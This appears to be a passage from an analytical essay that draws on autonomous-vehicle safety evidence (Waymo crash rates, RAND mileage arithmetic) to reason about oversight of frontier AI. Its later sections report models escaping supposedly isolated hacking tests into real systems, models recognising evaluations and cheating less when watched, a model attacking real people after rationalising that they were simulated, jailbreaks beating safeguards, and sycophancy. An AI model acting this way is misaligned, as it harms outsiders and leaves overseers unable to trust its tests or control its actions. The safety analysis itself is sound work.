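The NTSB has investigated only a handful of automated driving cases, all of them after something had gone wrong. If ten developers each put a lone safety driver in their test cars and one of those cars killed somebody, only that company would get a detailed public report. Readers would learn how one lone driver failed, but not whether the practice leads to a death every million miles or every hundred million. Estimating that would require mileage and crash counts from companies using one person per car and from companies using two.

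This problem affects some findings less. Parasuraman and colleagues compared groups of people working under different conditions, so their results on complacency don't depend on what happened in Tempe.

Hindsight is a separate problem. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people accounts of little-known historical events. People who were told an ending, true or false, rated it as more likely than people who were told none, and they were largely unaware of the effect. Crash investigators always know the outcome, so they may make the same error. A fairer test of a company's judgment would be to mix the famous warning with others from the same months, hide the outcome, and ask engineers which ones justified a halt. The same caution applies to the emails in which OpenAI employees warned about monitoring, because those emails became news only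 after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Waymo's crash rates

Estimating a crash rate requires a count of crashes and a count of miles, and Waymo publishes both. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It compared 11 types of crash with police-reported crashes of human drivers and found lower rates for Waymo. The company's own figures now cover 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), is a separate comparison from the insurers' institute IIHS. The crash rates in its row below come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

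| Source and miles | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, about 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

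Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. By the author's calculation, the human rate would be about 2.6 without that correction, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. The serious-injury result rests on only about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Chance alone could hardly explain that difference, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three extends to about 9, which is still some 85 per cent below the benchmark.

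The IIHS researchers read the reports that companies file with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They are independent of Waymo, although it supplied some of the mileage data. The gap between Waymo and human drivers was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Yet San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes in Waymo's own data, at 90 per cent, although the two sources count different things. One explanation may be that people in San Francisco report few minor crashes, which would make human drivers look safer in the IIHS comparison.

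Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates, but it is not evidence about other companies' cars. The record is also consistent with the recall over school buses, because a fleet can be far safer on average and still have a dangerous fault in one situation.

### The cost of waiting

Waymo's figures imply that human drivers, crashing at the benchmark rate, would have had about 841 more crashes with injuries over those 271.3 million miles. Excess caution therefore hurts people too, although nobody can name the victims or investigate their crashes. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, develops this argument. It compares a modelled country that allows automated cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with one that waits until they are 75 or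 90 per cent safer. In most scenarios, the first country saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades.

The argument holds only if the cars really are safer when they go on sale. Neither Uber in 2018 nor Cruise in 2023 had evidence as good as Waymo has now, and a company that assumes its cars are safer can use the argument to excuse almost any risk. A fatal failure can also delay the whole technology, much as Uber's kept that company off public roads for nine months.

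Weighing early release against delay is harder for frontier AI than for robotaxis. A robotaxi replaces a human driver whose crash rate is known, but a general-purpose model has no single human counterpart, because one customer uses it to look for a new drug and another to write malware. People who want to release a model sooner and people who want to wait are therefore both mostly guessing how much harm they would prevent.

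### How many miles would prove a fleet safe?

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a safe fleet must drive for years before its safety can be proven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), also at RAND, calculated this in *Driving to Safety* from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Call that rate r, so r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. If deaths happen independently, the chance of none in n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn). To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet is no worse than r, the test must be long enough that a fleet with exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

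e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. One death along the way would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fleet's actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur at the human rate.

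Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the first figure, but its table does not separate deaths from serious injuries, so the comparison cannot settle the question. The national death rate also includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's benchmarks leave out freeways. Waymo has also changed its software many times. Serious injuries are a more useful measure than deaths because they are more common. At the human rate of 0.21 such crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without one would give the same 95 per cent confidence.

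### AI has no equivalent of a mile

AI developers can collect trials much faster than car companies, but it is hard to decide which trials count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

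Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar severity.

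Four cases in 481 million is a rate of one in 120 million, and three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. The second rate is about 2,500 times the first. Both are correct, but the first includes many runs in which the model had no way to reach anyone else's computer. A car's crash rate per hour would similarly look lower if it included hours parked in a garage.

Even a well-chosen unit leaves problems. One agent task may be to tidy a spreadsheet and the next to test a bank's defences. Developers replace models every few months, and the count for a new model starts again from zero. The formula for miles also assumes that the next trial will resemble the last ones and that someone notices every failure. Neither assumption holds for agents. Reporting incidents relative to use, the lesson from vehicles, is therefore more demanding for AI, because a developer has to explain what it counted, what it left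 out and how many failures its search was likely to miss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research needs, notes that even basic measures of how far AI has automated AI research, including counts of the times an AI subverted its developer's controls, still need development.

### Harm that nobody can see

A crash has a time, a place and usually a witness, whereas AI can do harm in small amounts spread over millions of people. When OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Suppose, for illustration, that flattery led one extra user in a million to give up a medicine they needed each week. That would be 500 extra people a week. If one make of car killed 500 extra people in a week, the whole country would know. The 500 ChatGPT users would be much harder to detect. If 100 in a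 million would have stopped their medicine anyway, the normal weekly total would be 50,000, and chance alone would move it by a couple of hundred either way. An increase of 500 might just show up if somebody counted every case and nothing else changed, but nobody keeps such a count.

Vehicles can cause diffuse harm too, as Cruise's stalled cars did when they held up traffic and emergency crews. But diffuse harm is common enough with AI to weaken the case for relying on incident reports, which capture only events that someone recognised. A developer also has to look for effects that no user would report. It could leave a random group of users on the old model for a few weeks and compare how they fare with users of the new one, provided it measures more than which model people prefer.

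### Models that cannot be recalled

OpenAI took about a day to return its users to the earlier GPT-4o, which is quicker than any vehicle recall in this field. It could do this because it ran every copy of the model on its own computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run them privately and remove the safeguards by further training. Later fixes will reach those copies only if their owners install them. The developer has the same problem if the weights are stolen.

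For open-weight models, the lessons about stand-downs and repairs are much less useful, and the lessons about checks before release become more demanding, because the developer must gather beforehand the evidence that Waymo gathered on the road. The developer could offer the model through its own service for some months and publish the weights only if nothing serious went wrong. That would still leave a gap in the evidence, because people with the weights can remove safeguards that users of the hosted version cannot.

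### Users who attack the safeguards

Some users of AI models deliberately try to defeat the safeguards and share what works, whereas Elaine Herzberg was not trying to confuse Uber's software. A flaw that appears in one prompt in a billion might never affect ordinary users, but once somebody publishes the prompt, anyone can use it. A long record of harmless use is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand attackers. This weakens the lesson from Waymo's record, because the statistics that support it assume that failures occur by chance.

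An attacker also changes how much a second layer of protection helps. If two independent safeguards each miss 1 per cent of random faults, together they miss 1 in 10,000. But an attacker who can test them separately, and needs ten hours to beat each one, gets through both in about twenty hours, so the second safeguard only doubles the time needed. The NTSB's advice to keep independent layers still applies, but each layer has to withstand someone who has studied it, and it helps if a refusal does not reveal which layer caused it.

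Developers have made models slower to jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way.

### Danger before release

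Cars can also do harm before release, as Uber's prototype did in Tempe, but their testing is more visible to outsiders. Other road users could see Uber's test cars, and California required a permit for such tests. An AI company can run a model far more capable than its public ones without anyone outside the company knowing.

Anthropic judges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that, for some kinds of misaligned behaviour, catastrophic harm is more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". If they are right, a review just before public launch comes too late for some of the worst cases, and outside checks need to begin when staff first give a model access to tools and internal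 systems.

Uber trained its safety drivers on a closed course, which was safe because a fence separated it from traffic. In the four break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests, the models reached the internet from a test environment that everyone believed was cut off from it. The break-ins suggest that before each dangerous test, somebody should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and record that the attempt failed.

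### Harms too large to learn from

Crash investigation works because society can survive most failures. The Tempe crash killed one woman, and developers everywhere could read why it happened. If an AI system helped cause a pandemic or disabled a country's power grid, even an excellent report two years later would do little to make up for the harm.

A clean record cannot rule out such events either. By the same arithmetic as for miles, a developer would have to operate for about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that its annual chance of causing one is below 1 in 1,000. Ten developers operating at the same time would need about 300 years, and their models would have to stay the same throughout.

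This is the most serious failure of the comparison. It undermines the practice of fixing problems as accidents reveal them, and it makes advance review and minimum requirements more important than they are for cars. The evidence has to come from lesser events that share a cause with the feared one, such as an agent trying and failing to copy itself out of a company, and from tests that attack each barrier. People can still disagree about how far either kind of evidence applies to the feared event.

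Fear of the worst case can also justify endless delay, because nobody can prove that a catastrophe is impossible. It helps to sort risks by whether the harm can be undone. A developer can fix a flattering chatbot after launch, so it can reasonably learn from ordinary use. But it needs a much stronger case for release before giving outsiders access to a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

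### Models that suspect a test

A car behaves better during an inspection only if someone designed it to. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run cleanly only while the test lasted. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road. AI models, by contrast, can now recognise tests without anyone having programmed them to.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts.

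A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that suspicion of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company hardly estimated whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

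Other experiments have had mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment with a task that tempted the model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line barely affected its predecessor, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. A developer relying on runs with that line would have missed about four-fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating.

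Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found the opposite bias in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. That may also explain peralice's result, since the added line revealed what the benchmark measured.

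A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also be more dangerous. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Unlike a crash recorder, a model can rationalise, so investigators should treat its written reasoning more like a witness statement than like Uber's sensor data.

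Together, these results weaken any lesson that relies on tests before release, because nobody can yet say which way a given test is biased. They also make monitoring after release more demanding, since a developer now has to compare each new model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use. OpenAI has started to track the difference. An outside evaluator would need records of real use as well as the test results to check OpenAI's figures, and users' privacy limits how many of those records a company can share.
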